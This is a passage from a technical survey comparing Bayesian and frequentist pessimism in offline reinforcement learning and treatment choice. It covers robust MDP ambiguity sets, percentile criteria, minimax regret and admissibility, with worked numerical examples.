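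There is also a frequentist version. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, define it for a pair of algorithms, F to compute a policy from a dataset and G to estimate that policy's return. For a true model P*, the pair must satisfy

P( return of F(D) under P* ≥ G(D) | P* ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both the dataset and the policy are random, so the condition accounts for choosing a policy because it looked good on the data. Even a bad policy can meet the condition if G always equals the lowest possible return. The aim is to find a pair with a high G.

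### Two regions that contain the true model

Robust MDPs are the usual way to approximate both criteria, and the quality of the approximation depends on the ambiguity sets. Petrik and Russell compare three constructions. The first is a frequentist confidence region based on Hoeffding's inequality. It is centred on the observed frequencies of next states and contains every list of probabilities within a distance ψ, where distance means the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 norm). With n recorded moves for a given state and action, S states and A actions,

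ψ = √( (2/n) · ln( S·A·2^S / δ ) ).

The 2^S appears because the L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of states. For a single set, the probability that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by ψ/2 or more is at most exp(−nψ²/2), by Hoeffding's inequality. There are 2^S sets of states and S·A state-action pairs, and the chance of any error is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound). Setting S·A·2^S·exp(−nψ²/2) equal to δ and solving for ψ gives the formula.

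To keep ψ fixed as the number of states S grows, the agent needs roughly S times as many records for each pair as it would with one state, so the total dataset grows about as S². With 50 states, 5 actions, 20 records for each pair and δ = 5%, ψ is 2.08. No two distributions are more than 2 apart, so the region contains every distribution, just as it would with no data.

Petrik and Russell also derive a smaller frequentist region for cases where the value function is known to decrease from the first state to the last. Only S sets of states then matter (the first state, the first two, and so on), so S replaces 2^S. In the same example, this reduces the radius to 1.11 without using a prior.

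The second construction is a Bayesian credible region. For each state and action, the agent draws many lists of next-state probabilities from the posterior (1,000 in the experiments). It centres the region on the posterior mean and sets the radius to the smallest L1 distance that leaves out no more than a share δ/(S·A) of the samples. In RiverSwim, which has twelve state-action pairs, each region must contain 99.6% of its samples for all twelve to contain the true probabilities with 95% joint probability. An informative prior can make these regions much smaller than Hoeffding's.

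### Why containing the true model is more than safety requires

Both regions give a guarantee about every value function at once. Let p* be the true list of next-state probabilities for one state and action. If 𝒫 contains p* with posterior probability 1 − δ, then

P( min over p in 𝒫 of p·v ≤ p*·v, for every v | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The words "for every v" are inside the brackets, so a model counts as a failure if the inequality breaks for any value function at all. Yet the agent uses only one value function, the v̂ that solves its robust MDP. Petrik and Russell show that it is enough to have

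P( min over p in 𝒫 of p·v̂ ≤ p*·v̂ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With several states and actions, δ is again divided among them. The Bayesian can treat v̂ as fixed because it depends only on the data. For a frequentist, both v̂ and the estimation errors vary across repeated datasets, so a bound for one value function chosen in advance need not hold for v̂. One solution is to use a bound that covers all value functions.

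One of their examples has three states and one action. The data contain ten moves from the first state: three to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. Suppose that state 3 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so that p*·v is the probability of moving to state 3. If δ = 10% is divided equally over the three state-action pairs, each bound may fail 3.3% of the time. Under a uniform prior, the lower bounds are as follows.

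| Method | Must hold for | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding region | every value function | 0 |
| Credible region | every value function | 0.15 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | this value function | 0.09 |
| Exact binomial bound | this value function | 0.20 |
| Posterior quantile | this value function | 0.22 |

The Hoeffding region has a radius of 1.05. This lets the adversary move just over half of the probability, enough to remove state 3 altogether. The exact frequentist bound for the single value function is higher than the bound from the credible region, and nearly as high as the posterior quantile. (It is valid only if the value function was chosen before seeing the data.)

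### Fitting the set to the value function

The third construction is RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions). For a value function v, it first finds the posterior quantile g(v), the largest number that p*·v reaches or exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(S·A). The agent can estimate g(v) by sorting posterior samples by p·v. An ambiguity set is safe for v exactly when it includes at least one p with p·v ≤ g(v), so for a single value function the set can consist of one such p. Under a continuous posterior, that set has zero probability of containing the true model, but it still gives a valid lower bound.

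The difficulty is that the value function depends on the ambiguity sets, and the sets depend on the value function. RSVF therefore goes back and forth between them:

1. Start with a guess at the value function, such as the best one for the posterior-mean model.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest L1 ball that is safe for every value function on the list so far.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these sets.
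4. Stop if the sets are safe for the resulting value function. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

If the procedure stops, the bound on the return holds with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. It may not stop, in which case the agent can use the credible regions for any state-action pair that still fails the test.

Petrik and Russell first test the three methods on a single transition to five states worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They draw the true probabilities from a uniform prior, simulate 200 datasets of each size and compute lower bounds at 95% confidence. The Hoeffding and credible regions give bounds that are too high in 0% of datasets. RSVF's bounds are too high in about 5%, as intended, and are the tightest of the three. Using the mean estimate comes closer to the true value but gives no meaningful protection. Because the true probabilities came from the prior, the 5%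 rate is evidence that the calculation works, but it doesn't show that the bound would hold with a bad prior.

On RiverSwim, with a uniform prior over next states and 100 repetitions, credible regions improve only slightly on Hoeffding's, while RSVF improves significantly on both. All robust methods have a violation rate of 0%, so even RSVF is more cautious than requested. The same happens in a pest-control problem with an informative prior and 90% confidence, although the credible regions do benefit from that prior. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, Russel and Petrik (2018) attribute the remaining caution to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity.

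### Taking a quantile at every step

Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without explicit ambiguity sets. Their value-at-risk Bellman operator replaces the adversary's minimum with a posterior quantile:

v̂(s) = max over a of VaR_α[ r(s, a) + γ p·v̂ ]

VaR_α is the α quantile of the bracketed quantity when p is drawn from the posterior. The paper also lets the reward depend on the next state. The agent starts with any value function, computes the right-hand side from posterior samples, and repeats with the result. Each round shrinks the largest difference between any two value functions to at most γ times its previous size, so the process converges to a unique solution. With α = δ/S, the solution is a lower bound on the policy's value in all S states at once, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For a normal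 posterior, the quantile is the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

In an example that illustrates the difference, a starting state leads to one of three final states. The rewards for the three moves are 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and the posterior over their probabilities is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), the three-outcome counterpart of a Beta distribution. The posterior mean is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), which gives an expected reward of 0.19. The bound must hold with 80% probability.

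The credible region, computed from 100 posterior samples, has a radius of 0.277. The adversary can move half of this, about 0.14, in probability to the bad outcome, raising that outcome's probability from 0.04 to 0.18. The guaranteed reward is then 0.25 × 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.025. In the paper, taking the 20% quantile of the reward directly gives 0.17.

The exact quantile is a little lower. The reward is 0.25 − 1.25q, where q, the probability of the bad outcome, has a Beta(1, 20) distribution. The 80% quantile of q is 1 − 0.2^(1/20) = 0.077, so the exact bound is 0.153. An estimate from 100 samples could easily differ from the exact bound by this much.

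Most of the posterior uncertainty in this example is about how probability is split between the two good outcomes. The split does not affect the reward, but uncertainty about it enlarges the L1 ball in all directions, including the one that does affect the reward. The bound of 0.025 therefore holds with posterior probability 98%, although the agent asked for only 80%.

The problem grows with the number of states. For large datasets, Lobo and colleagues show that any credible region must extend, in some direction, at least √χ² / z times as far as the set implied by their operator. Here χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, and z is the 1 − α quantile of the standard normal. At α = 5%, the factor is 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50. That direction may not be the one in which the value function varies, so the factor is not a general estimate of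 how much return an agent loses.

Their experiments score each policy by the 5% quantile of its return over posterior models that were not used to train it, so the score measures the policy's quality, not the tightness of the bound. In a pest-control problem with 50 states, the operator's policy scores −4,577, the best policy from a credible region scores −5,408, and those from Hoeffding regions score about −9,100. However, a bound that is far too low can still rank policies correctly. On RiverSwim, the operator's policy scores 68.5 and those from most credible regions score 67.3, so the wider sets lower the score only slightly.

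A method that maximises the average return over the posterior does slightly better than the operator on an inventory problem, 460.6 against 458.0. At a 30% quantile it also does better on RiverSwim and the 50-state problem. This is possible because the operator maximises only a lower bound on the percentile criterion, taking a low quantile in every state as if all the estimates were bad together. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose a policy passes once through each of six states, whose contributions to the return have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation 1. The 5% quantile of the total is 4.0 below the mean. With α = 5%/6, the operator subtracts 2.39 for each state, or 14.4 in all. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores such relationships between states.

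### A recent credible bound for offline control

Many algorithms bound the values of actions directly, without using a model. *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation from each action's posterior mean value, and penalises policies that depart from the behaviour in the data. The difference is a credible lower bound, though the paper also calls it a lower confidence bound.

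Its main theorem uses a different formula and claims that the bounds hold with high probability over datasets, which is a frequentist guarantee. The formula's margin for error in the transition probabilities is √( 2 ln(2SA/δ) / (α₀ + n) ), up to an unspecified constant, where α₀ is the weight of the prior measured in imaginary records. The margin shrinks as α₀ grows, whether or not the prior is right. With no data, 36 states, 4 actions, δ = 5% and a prior worth 1,000 records, the margin is 0.13, but the distance between the true probabilities and the prior's could be nearly 2. So the claim cannot hold for all possible transition probabilities without some limit on the prior.

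The experimental results are mixed. On a gridworld with 36 states and about 15,000 recorded moves, the method's average return is 0.63, compared with 0.32 for imitating the data and −0.20 for a method without pessimism. On CartPole, a balancing task with 3,030 recorded moves, Chatterjee uses the disagreement among five neural networks in place of a posterior. This version comes close to the maximum of 500 early in training but ends at 200.5, below both imitation (499.7) and the method without pessimism (284.1).

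### How much of the conservatism comes from the statistical school?

Behzadian and colleagues vary the shape of the ambiguity sets separately from whether they are Bayesian or frequentist. They show that an agent's loss relative to the percentile optimum is at most the largest span among its ambiguity sets divided by 1 − γ. The span is the greatest difference in expected value between any two models in a set, so even a large set keeps the bound small if its models give similar expected values.

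They therefore measure distance with more weight on states whose values are far from the median. This makes the set narrower where an error would affect the policy's value more, and wider elsewhere. They then resize the set so that it still contains the true model with the required probability. In the Dirichlet(10, 10, 1) example, their evenly weighted set guarantees a value of −0.06 and their reshaped set guarantees 0.16, which is again slightly above the exact quantile.

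The next table gives the returns guaranteed at 95% confidence using L1 sets and 20 records for each state and action. The figure after each task is the return the agent would expect without any pessimism.

| Task | Frequentist, even weights | Bayesian, even weights | Frequentist, reshaped | Bayesian, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim (63,080) | 12,555 | 25,252 | 29,472 | 47,284 |
| Machine replacement (−16.8) | −115.0 | −42.0 | −34.5 | −23.7 |
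| Pest control (−4,127) | −27,501 | −25,741 | −27,047 | −12,200 |
| Inventory (163.1) | −8.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| CartPole (11.1) | 2.8 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 |

On RiverSwim, switching to a posterior closes 25% of the gap between the guaranteed and expected returns, reshaping closes 33%, and doing both closes 69%. Machine replacement follows a similar pattern, with larger gains from each change. In pest control and CartPole, either change alone closes at most 12% of the gap, but together they close about two-thirds. These tasks have 50 and 200 states, and reshaping alone probably helps little because the Hoeffding sets are too large after 20 records. Inventory management remains difficult under every method.

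The Bayesian columns also have advantages that do not come from the prior's information about likely outcomes. Their sets come from posterior samples, while the frequentist sets rely on a loose inequality, and the RiverSwim prior rules out impossible moves. The Bayesian guarantees may also be too high, because Behzadian and colleagues report drawing only 20 posterior samples, too few to estimate the 0.4% tail that the union bound requires on RiverSwim.

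In the three-state example, where none of this interferes, replacing an exact frequentist bound with a posterior quantile raises the bound only from 0.20 to 0.22. Requiring the Bayesian bound to hold only for the value function in use raises it from 0.15 to 0.22. With little prior information, most of the avoidable conservatism therefore seems to come from loose inequalities and from sets that protect against irrelevant errors, rather than from the frequentist requirement. An informative prior can raise the bound much more if the prior is correct.

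The Bayesian approach makes it easier to remove the excess, because an agent can fit its sets to the value function without new data. Behzadian and colleagues' frequentist guarantee requires the weights that shape the sets to be independent of the data used to size them. Strictly, then, a frequentist agent must set aside some of its records to choose the shape, which leaves fewer for the bound.

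## Which kind of pessimism keeps worst-case regret low?

A lower bound is useful only if ranking options by it leads to good choices. The minimax regret criterion ranks decision rules by their largest expected regret over all possible truths, where the expectation is over random datasets. Pessimistic rules do well by this criterion if the data are sure to cover a good option. Without that assumption, they have no general advantage over the greedy rule. In the simplest two-option problem, choosing by a 95% lower bound gives about five times the greedy rule's worst-case regret.

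### A regret bound that depends only on the best option

Suppose option i has true value μᵢ and estimate μ̂ᵢ, and every estimate is within bᵢ of the truth. The pessimistic rule picks the option c with the highest μ̂ − b. If a is the best option, then

μ_a − μ_c ≤ μ_a − (μ̂_c − b_c) ≤ μ_a − (μ̂_a − b_a) ≤ 2b_a.

The first inequality holds because c is worth at least its lower bound, and the second because no option has a higher lower bound than c. The third holds because μ̂_a is at most b_a below μ_a, so the lower bound for a is at most 2b_a below μ_a. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, believe that this inequality was already folklore.

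The pessimistic rule's bound does not depend on b_c, the error of the chosen option. For the greedy rule, similar steps give only a bound of b_a + b_c, and c may be the option with the fewest records. Suppose, for example, that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that one of twenty options has 1,000 records while the others have ten each. Hoeffding's inequality, applied in both directions to all twenty options at once, gives b = 0.058 for the first option and 0.578 for the rest, with 95% confidence. If the well-recorded option is the best, regret is at most 0.116 under the pessimistic rule and at most 0.636 under the greedy rule.

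The derivation is plain algebra, so both frequentists and Bayesians can use it. If the error limits all hold in 95% of repeated datasets, or all hold with 95% posterior probability, then so does the limit on regret.

In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) prove a version for cases where the best option has few records. The regret is at most the minimum over all options i of (μ_a − μᵢ) + 2bᵢ. In the example, the pessimistic agent does at most 0.116 worse than the well-recorded option, whichever option is best.

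Buckman and colleagues also show that if an agent ranks options by any score, its regret is at most the sum of two terms. The first is small if there is a good option that the score does not underrate by much. The second is the largest amount by which the score overrates any option, so a single large overestimate can make the bound too large to be useful. Subtracting the full b removes the second term but doubles the uncertainty in the first. Subtracting only a fraction of b is a compromise, and they say the best fraction generally lies between 0 and 1.

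### When the data cover a good option

Rashidinejad and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C*. For a single choice among options, C* is one divided by the probability that a record concerns the best option, so if a fifth of the records concern it, C* is 5. Out of N records, roughly N/C* concern the best option. Ignoring logarithms, the pessimistic rule's expected regret is of order √(C*/N). This follows from the previous inequality, because b shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records on the best option. When C* is at least 2, no rule can achieve a better rate over all problems with that C*.

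If more than half the records concern the best option, an agent can do much better by ignoring the rewards and picking the option with the most records. Under the formula in the paper, with 1,000 records and a 60% share for the best option, this rule's regret is on the order of one in a billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the pessimistic rule cannot be optimal across the whole range of C* unless the agent knows which part of the range applies. But the most-recorded option is a good choice only if whoever collected the data chose well. Buckman and colleagues point out that many random actions in the data would spoil imitation but not greatly affect a pessimistic rule.

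When the best action depends on the situation, the case for pessimism is stronger. With S ≥ 2 possible situations, the pessimistic rule's regret is of order √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that this is the best possible rate for every C*, and the rule can be used without knowing C*. If all the data come from an optimal policy, C* is 1 and the regret falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N. For problems with many steps, they prove nearly the same result and conjecture that the remaining gap can be closed.

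Xiao and colleagues describe a related 2020 result by Jin, Yang and Wang that the pessimistic rule is minimax optimal if each problem is weighted according to the variance that the optimal policy incurs. This criterion allows large regret where the optimal policy's value is hard to estimate from the data, but not where it is easy.

Buckman and colleagues argue that most realistic tasks have a huge number of bad policies and few good ones, and that the data leave the value of most policies uncertain. A greedy agent will then probably overrate some bad policy and choose it. This is a plausibility argument about typical tasks, and it requires at least one good policy to have low uncertainty. Whether real datasets meet that requirement is an empirical question.

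### What happens without that assumption

Xiao and colleagues fix the number of records nᵢ for each of k options and allow any true means between 0 and 1. The best option may therefore be the one with the fewest records. They study rules that choose the highest value of

μ̂ᵢ + α/√nᵢ.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when α is zero and optimistic when α is positive. An optimistic rule favors options with few records.

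They first prove that every rule has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times 1/√n, where n is the smallest number of records for any option. To see why, suppose that one option has a known value and the other is better or worse than it by Δ, with equal probability. A rule's worst-case regret cannot be lower than its average regret over these two cases. If Δ is about 1/√n and individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the n records will often make the worse option look better, so no rule can reliably choose the better one. The paper's constant for this example is 1/13. If m options each have about n records and one is slightly better than the rest, the bound grows by a factor of about √(ln m).

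They then prove that, for a suitable δ, the worst-case regret is at most 12√(ln(k/δ)/n) whenever α is between −√(2 ln(k/δ)) and +√(2 ln(k/δ)). This range includes the greedy rule and the usual lower and upper confidence bounds. The agent can also be pessimistic about some options and optimistic about others. The upper limit on worst-case regret exceeds the lower limit only by a constant factor times about √(ln(kn)), so by this measure all of these rules are nearly minimax optimal.

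The two limits are far apart in practice. With two options, the upper limit falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only once each option has about 208 records. At that point the lower limit is 0.005, so one rule could have a hundred times the worst-case regret of another without contradicting the theorem.

The theorem is also consistent with the result of Rashidinejad and colleagues. They compare rules over problems in which the best option has a given share of the data, and the pessimistic rule has an advantage on those problems. Xiao and colleagues include problems in which the best option has hardly any data, and the pessimistic rule does badly on these.

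### Which rule wins on which problem

The pessimistic rule needs plenty of records on at least one good option, while the optimistic rule needs plenty on every option worse than some good one, so that it can rule those out. The limit Xiao and colleagues derive for the greedy rule is small only if both conditions hold for the same good option.

Their simulations support this. With 100 options whose means were evenly spaced over the scale, they gave 30% of the data to one option and divided the rest equally. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret when that option was the best or the tenth best. When they instead gave only a tiny share of the data to the best option, or to the best ten, the optimistic rule had the lowest regret.

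With two options and unequal numbers of records, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won on about half of the problems. As the number of options grew, the pessimistic rule quickly became the best of the three rules on nearly all problems. In these simulations, a randomly chosen half or quarter of the options had 100 records each and the others had fewer.

If the agent has unlimited data on m randomly chosen options and one record on each of the others, the optimistic rule has the better limit only if those m options are the m worst. The chance of this is 1 in 252 with ten options and m = 5, but 1 in 2 with two options and m = 1.

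The argument depends on the selection being random. Doctors mostly prescribe treatments they believe in, which should favour the pessimistic rule even more. But when an agent chooses between an established option and a new one, the new one has few records because it is new, which is no evidence that it is worse.

### No rule is nearly best on every problem

A stricter test than worst-case regret is whether a rule comes close to the best on every problem. Xiao and colleagues consider all rules whose worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the minimum. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret that any of these rules achieves on it. They prove that no rule stays within a constant factor of this benchmark on every problem as the data grow.

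For example, suppose that two options have 100 records each, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and option A is better by 0.5. The greedy rule picks the wrong option in one dataset in 4,900. A rule tilted towards A, which picks B only if B's average is ahead by more than 0.2, is wrong in one dataset in 2.7 million. If B is better by 0.5 instead, this rule is wrong in 1.7% of datasets, and a rule tilted towards B does far better. No rule can match both tilted rules on the problems that suit them. Both still qualify for the comparison because their worst-case regret is only about four times the greedy rule's.

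The small size of the regrets makes this impossibility less troubling. In the example, the greedy rule's expected regret is hundreds of times the benchmark but still only 0.0001, so the agent loses almost nothing. The problems in the proof also have a large gap between the options, and regret shrinks exponentially under either rule.

Xiao and colleagues then separate the rules by dividing the regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best option's value when the agent already knows which option is best. This difficulty is low when there are many records on the best option, so a rule then needs low regret to score well. The pessimistic rule's regret is within a factor of about √(ln N) of the difficulty on every problem. The greedy and optimistic rules can exceed that bound by an arbitrarily large amount, depending on the dataset.

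The result closely resembles the inequality at the start of the section, since 2b_a roughly measures this difficulty. Xiao and colleagues present it as a characterisation of pessimism. An agent can use it to judge when the pessimistic rule suits its aims. An agent that minds missing an excellent but little-tested option as much as any other loss has no reason to use these weights.

### Exact regret with two options

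Two decision rules can have the same regret rate even when one's regret is five times the other's. Econometricians have calculated the exact worst-case regret for a simple problem in which an agent either keeps a known option or switches to a new one. The estimated advantage of the new option is normally distributed around its true advantage θ, with a known standard error. All quantities below are measured in standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

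If the agent switches whenever the estimate is above a threshold T, its expected regret is

θ · Φ(T − θ) if the new option is better (θ > 0),

|θ| · Φ(−|θ| − T) if it is worse (θ < 0).

Each expression is the size of the loss times the probability of the wrong choice. As θ moves away from zero, mistakes become larger but less likely. For the greedy rule, T is 0 and the regret is highest when θ is 0.752 standard errors from zero in either direction. The agent is then wrong 22.6% of the time, so the worst-case regret is 0.752 × 0.226 = 0.170 standard errors.

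Requiring a 95% lower bound above zero means setting T to 1.645. Regret peaks when the new option is better by about 1.46, and the agent wrongly keeps the old one 57% of the time there. The worst-case regret is 0.837, or 4.9 times that of the greedy rule. The optimistic rule, which switches unless the 95% upper bound is below zero, has the same worst-case regret, but reaches it when the new option is worse by about 1.46.

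No rule has a lower worst-case regret than the greedy rule in this problem. Yata (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, credits this result to Hirano and Porter and to Tetenov. Yata's more general theorem, applied to two unknown options with normal data and unrestricted means, implies that the greedy rule is still minimax when one option has far more records than the other. An extra penalty on the option with fewer records therefore does not reduce the worst-case regret.

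### How much worse must a wrong switch be?

The pessimistic threshold makes sense if losing a given amount by wrongly switching is worse than losing the same amount by wrongly staying. Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, treats the two kinds of regret separately. The agent multiplies the largest regret from wrongly switching by a weight K, then picks the rule that minimizes the larger of this product and the largest regret from wrongly staying.

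*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of this literature, gives the weights that justify conventional significance tests. A one-sided 5% test, which is equivalent to requiring a 95% lower bound above zero, is minimax when K is about 102, and a 1% test is minimax when K is about 970. The next table shows these weights, recomputed, and adds an 80% bound, with regret in standard errors.

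| Lower bound that must be above zero | Largest regret from wrongly switching | Largest regret from wrongly staying | Weight K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (greedy rule) | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.045 | 0.438 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.008 | 0.837 | 102 |
| 99% | 0.0013 | 1.264 | 970 |

An agent that considers a wrong switch ten times as bad as a missed one should therefore use roughly an 80% bound. The weights are this large because regret depends on the size of a mistake as well as its probability. If probability alone mattered, the 5% test would need a weight of only 19, because it switches wrongly 5% of the time just on one side of θ = 0 and misses a good switch 95% of the time just on the other. But mistakes near zero cause almost no regret, and larger wrong switches are very unlikely under the 5% test.

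A weight of 102 can be defensible, since a new drug that kills patients may be a hundred times worse than a missed improvement of the same statistical size. But the agent ought to choose the weight for reasons like this, and the 95% level is usually chosen by convention.

Yata also compares the minimax rule with tests of the hypothesis that the new option is worse by at least some margin. If the margin is the difference at which the minimax rule's regret peaks, the matching test level in the simple problem is 22.6%. In Yata's wider class of problems, the theorem implies that this level can be higher but never lower, as long as the minimax rule does not randomise. (Against the hypothesis that the new option is merely no better, the greedy rule is a test at the 50% level.)

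### The running example again

We can do the same calculation for the agent that has a known option with a 62% success rate and ten trials of a new one. Each criterion sets a minimum number of successes for choosing the new option, and the binomial distribution then gives the expected regret at every true success rate.

| Criterion | Successes needed to switch | Largest regret from wrongly switching | Largest regret from wrongly staying |
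|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 7 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| 5% posterior quantile, uniform prior | 9 | 0.002 | 0.113 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.188 |
| Hoeffding, 95% | never switches | 0 | 0.380 |

No cutoff has lower worst-case regret than seven successes. The Bayesian bound does better than the exact frequentist bound here because it is less cautious, and the greedy rule, which is less cautious still, does better than both. The order reverses for an agent that cares only about avoiding wrong switches.

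Under minimax regret, an agent may even switch to an option that nobody has tried. Opocher describes a result by the economist Jörg Stoye in which the agent should switch with a probability of one minus the known option's success rate, or 38% in the example. The worst-case regret is then 0.236, against 0.38 for always staying. As before, an agent using either the frequentist bound or the uniform-prior credible bound would keep the known option. So would an agent using maximin, which maximises the worst-case value over all possible truths. Yata notes that critics regard maximin as unreasonably pessimistic.

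The greedy rule is not exactly minimax in every problem. Stoye also considered two unknown options in an experiment that assigned each trial to one of them at random. The exact minimax rule there picks the option with the larger surplus of successes over failures. If one option has nine successes in twelve trials and the other has seven in eight, both have a surplus of six, so the agent tosses a coin, even though the second option has the higher success rate. This rule is slightly pessimistic about the option with fewer trials when success rates are above one half, and slightly optimistic about it when they are below.

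The data may also come from a population that differs from the one in which the agent will act. Suppose this difference could shift the new option's advantage by up to B standard errors in either direction. Stoye showed that the greedy rule is still minimax if B is at most 1.25. For larger shifts, the minimax rule adds random noise to the estimate and switches if the result is positive. With B = 2 and an estimate of 1.645, the agent would switch with probability 91%, unless a shift that large could outweigh any possible advantage. An agent minimizing worst-case regret therefore hedges between the options when the possible shift is large, while an agent using a lower bound widened to allow for the shift would keep the known option.

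### Rates and constants

The two literatures are compatible because they compare rules by different standards. Xiao and colleagues compare how fast worst-case regret shrinks as data accumulate, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The econometric results give the constants. In the problem with a known option, every fixed threshold has worst-case regret proportional to the standard error, and therefore to 1/√n. These rules all have the same rate, but the 95% bound has 4.9 times the worst-case regret of the greedy rule.

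The logarithmic factor also matters, because it lets the penalty in Xiao and colleagues' theorem grow slowly with the number of records. If the agent uses the largest permitted penalty on a new option whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, its worst-case regret is 5.1 times the greedy rule's after 208 records and 8 times after 10,000. The ratio rises even though both rules improve with more data.

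Opocher leaves the computer science literature out of the review but adds that reconciling it with the econometrics would be valuable. The two differ largely because they address different problems. Econometricians often compare two policies using an experiment designed for the purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent chooses among a vast number of policies, most of which have almost no data. The optimizer's curse is more severe with so many options, and the exact two-option results do not show how the greedy rule compares in that setting.

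Opocher notes two weaknesses of minimax regret. The truths that produce the worst case are sometimes implausible, and the guarantee concerns the average over datasets, so the agent cannot use it to judge how good a choice from this dataset is. A lower confidence bound comes closer to providing that, because the agent can report a value that the chosen option is likely to reach, if the bounds hold for all options at once. Opocher describes recent methods with this aim, including one by Chernozhukov and colleagues that picks the policy with the highest lower confidence bound. With these methods, the agent gives up some estimated performance in exchange for a guarantee it can report. This is a good reason to use a lower bound, but it is separate from keeping worst-case regret low.

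### The least favourable prior

The usual way to prove that a rule is minimax for regret is to find a least favourable prior, even though the definition of minimax regret doesn't involve one. A prior is least favourable if it makes the lowest achievable average regret as high as possible. In the problem with a known option, this prior gives probability one half to each of θ = 0.752 and θ = −0.752.

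An agent's best strategy against this prior is to follow the sign of the estimate. It is then wrong 22.6% of the time and loses 0.752 when it is wrong, for an average regret of 0.170. A rule's worst-case regret is at least its average regret under any prior, so every rule has a worst case of at least 0.170. The greedy rule's worst case is exactly 0.170, so it is minimax.

The minimax rule is therefore also a Bayesian rule that chooses the option with the higher posterior mean. An agent with the same prior could instead rank options by the 5% posterior quantile. Because the posterior has only two possible values, this quantile is negative until the probability of the lower value falls below 5%, which requires an estimate of at least 1.96 standard errors. The resulting worst-case regret is 1.02, six times the minimum.

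The least favourable prior is used to find the hardest problem at a given sample size, but it is hard to hold as a belief. Its two values are 0.752 standard errors from zero, so they move closer to zero as the planned sample grows, even though the new option's true advantage does not depend on the number of trials planned.

A different measure of loss leads to a different least favourable prior. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* considers an agent that wants to avoid large regrets in particular and therefore minimises the average squared regret. One might expect such an agent to be pessimistic. In fact, *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) finds a rule that treats the two options symmetrically and gives the new one to a fraction of the population. In Opocher's account, that fraction is

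e^(2.46t) / (1 + e^(2.46t)),

where t is the estimate in standard errors. It is 50% at t = 0, 77% at t = 0.5 and 98% at t = 1.645. The formula is also the posterior probability that the new option is better, under a prior split equally between θ = 1.23 and θ = −1.23. Greater aversion to large regrets thus produces a mixture of options, where a mixture is possible, and no general preference for the better-known one.

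### What this implies for credible bounds

A credible lower bound has no worst-case regret guarantee that holds for every prior. In the normal problem, the prior affects the choice only through the threshold T that it implies. With a flat prior, the 5% posterior quantile is positive when the estimate is above 1.645, so the rule is the same as with a 95% confidence bound and the worst-case regret is 0.837.

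Now suppose that the prior for θ is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of one standard error of the estimate. The posterior mean is half the estimate, but the posterior standard deviation is still 0.71 standard errors. The threshold rises to 2.33, which is also the threshold of a 1% test, and the worst-case regret rises to 1.26. Both the prior, which shrinks the estimate towards zero, and the use of a low quantile make this agent pessimistic.

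An optimistic prior has the opposite effect. If its centre is 2.33 standard errors above zero and its standard deviation is the same as before, the threshold is zero. The agent then makes the same choices as the greedy rule and has the minimum worst-case regret, even though it ranks options by a 5% quantile. With a more optimistic prior, the threshold becomes negative and the worst-case regret rises again because of wrong switches.

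Each of these thresholds does best at some values of θ, so no rule in this family dominates another. Minimax regret is one way to choose among them, but an agent that trusts its posterior might prefer to minimise regret averaged over that posterior. An agent that wants low worst-case regret can work out the threshold implied by its prior and quantile, then check the regret on both sides of zero.

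## Does admissibility favour either rule?

Admissibility is a weaker standard than minimax regret. It rejects a rule only if some other rule does at least as well whatever the truth is, and better for at least one truth. In the problem with one known option, ranking by a posterior quantile, ranking by a lower confidence bound and never switching are all admissible. Admissibility therefore does not favour either ranking rule in this problem, although people often cite a theorem about it as an argument for Bayesian methods.

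### Risk functions and dominance

*Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* (Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2025) reviews Abraham Wald's framework for comparing rules. A rule's risk function gives its expected loss, here regret, over random datasets for every possible truth. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one truth.

The table compares four rules at two true values of the new option's advantage, again with a normally distributed estimate. All quantities are in standard errors.

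| Switch when the estimate is | Expected regret if the new option is better by 1 | Expected regret if it is worse by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0 (greedy rule) | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| above 1.645 (95% bound) | 0.740 | 0.004 |
| between 1 and 3 | 0.523 | 0.0227 |
| above 1.006 | 0.502 | 0.0224 |

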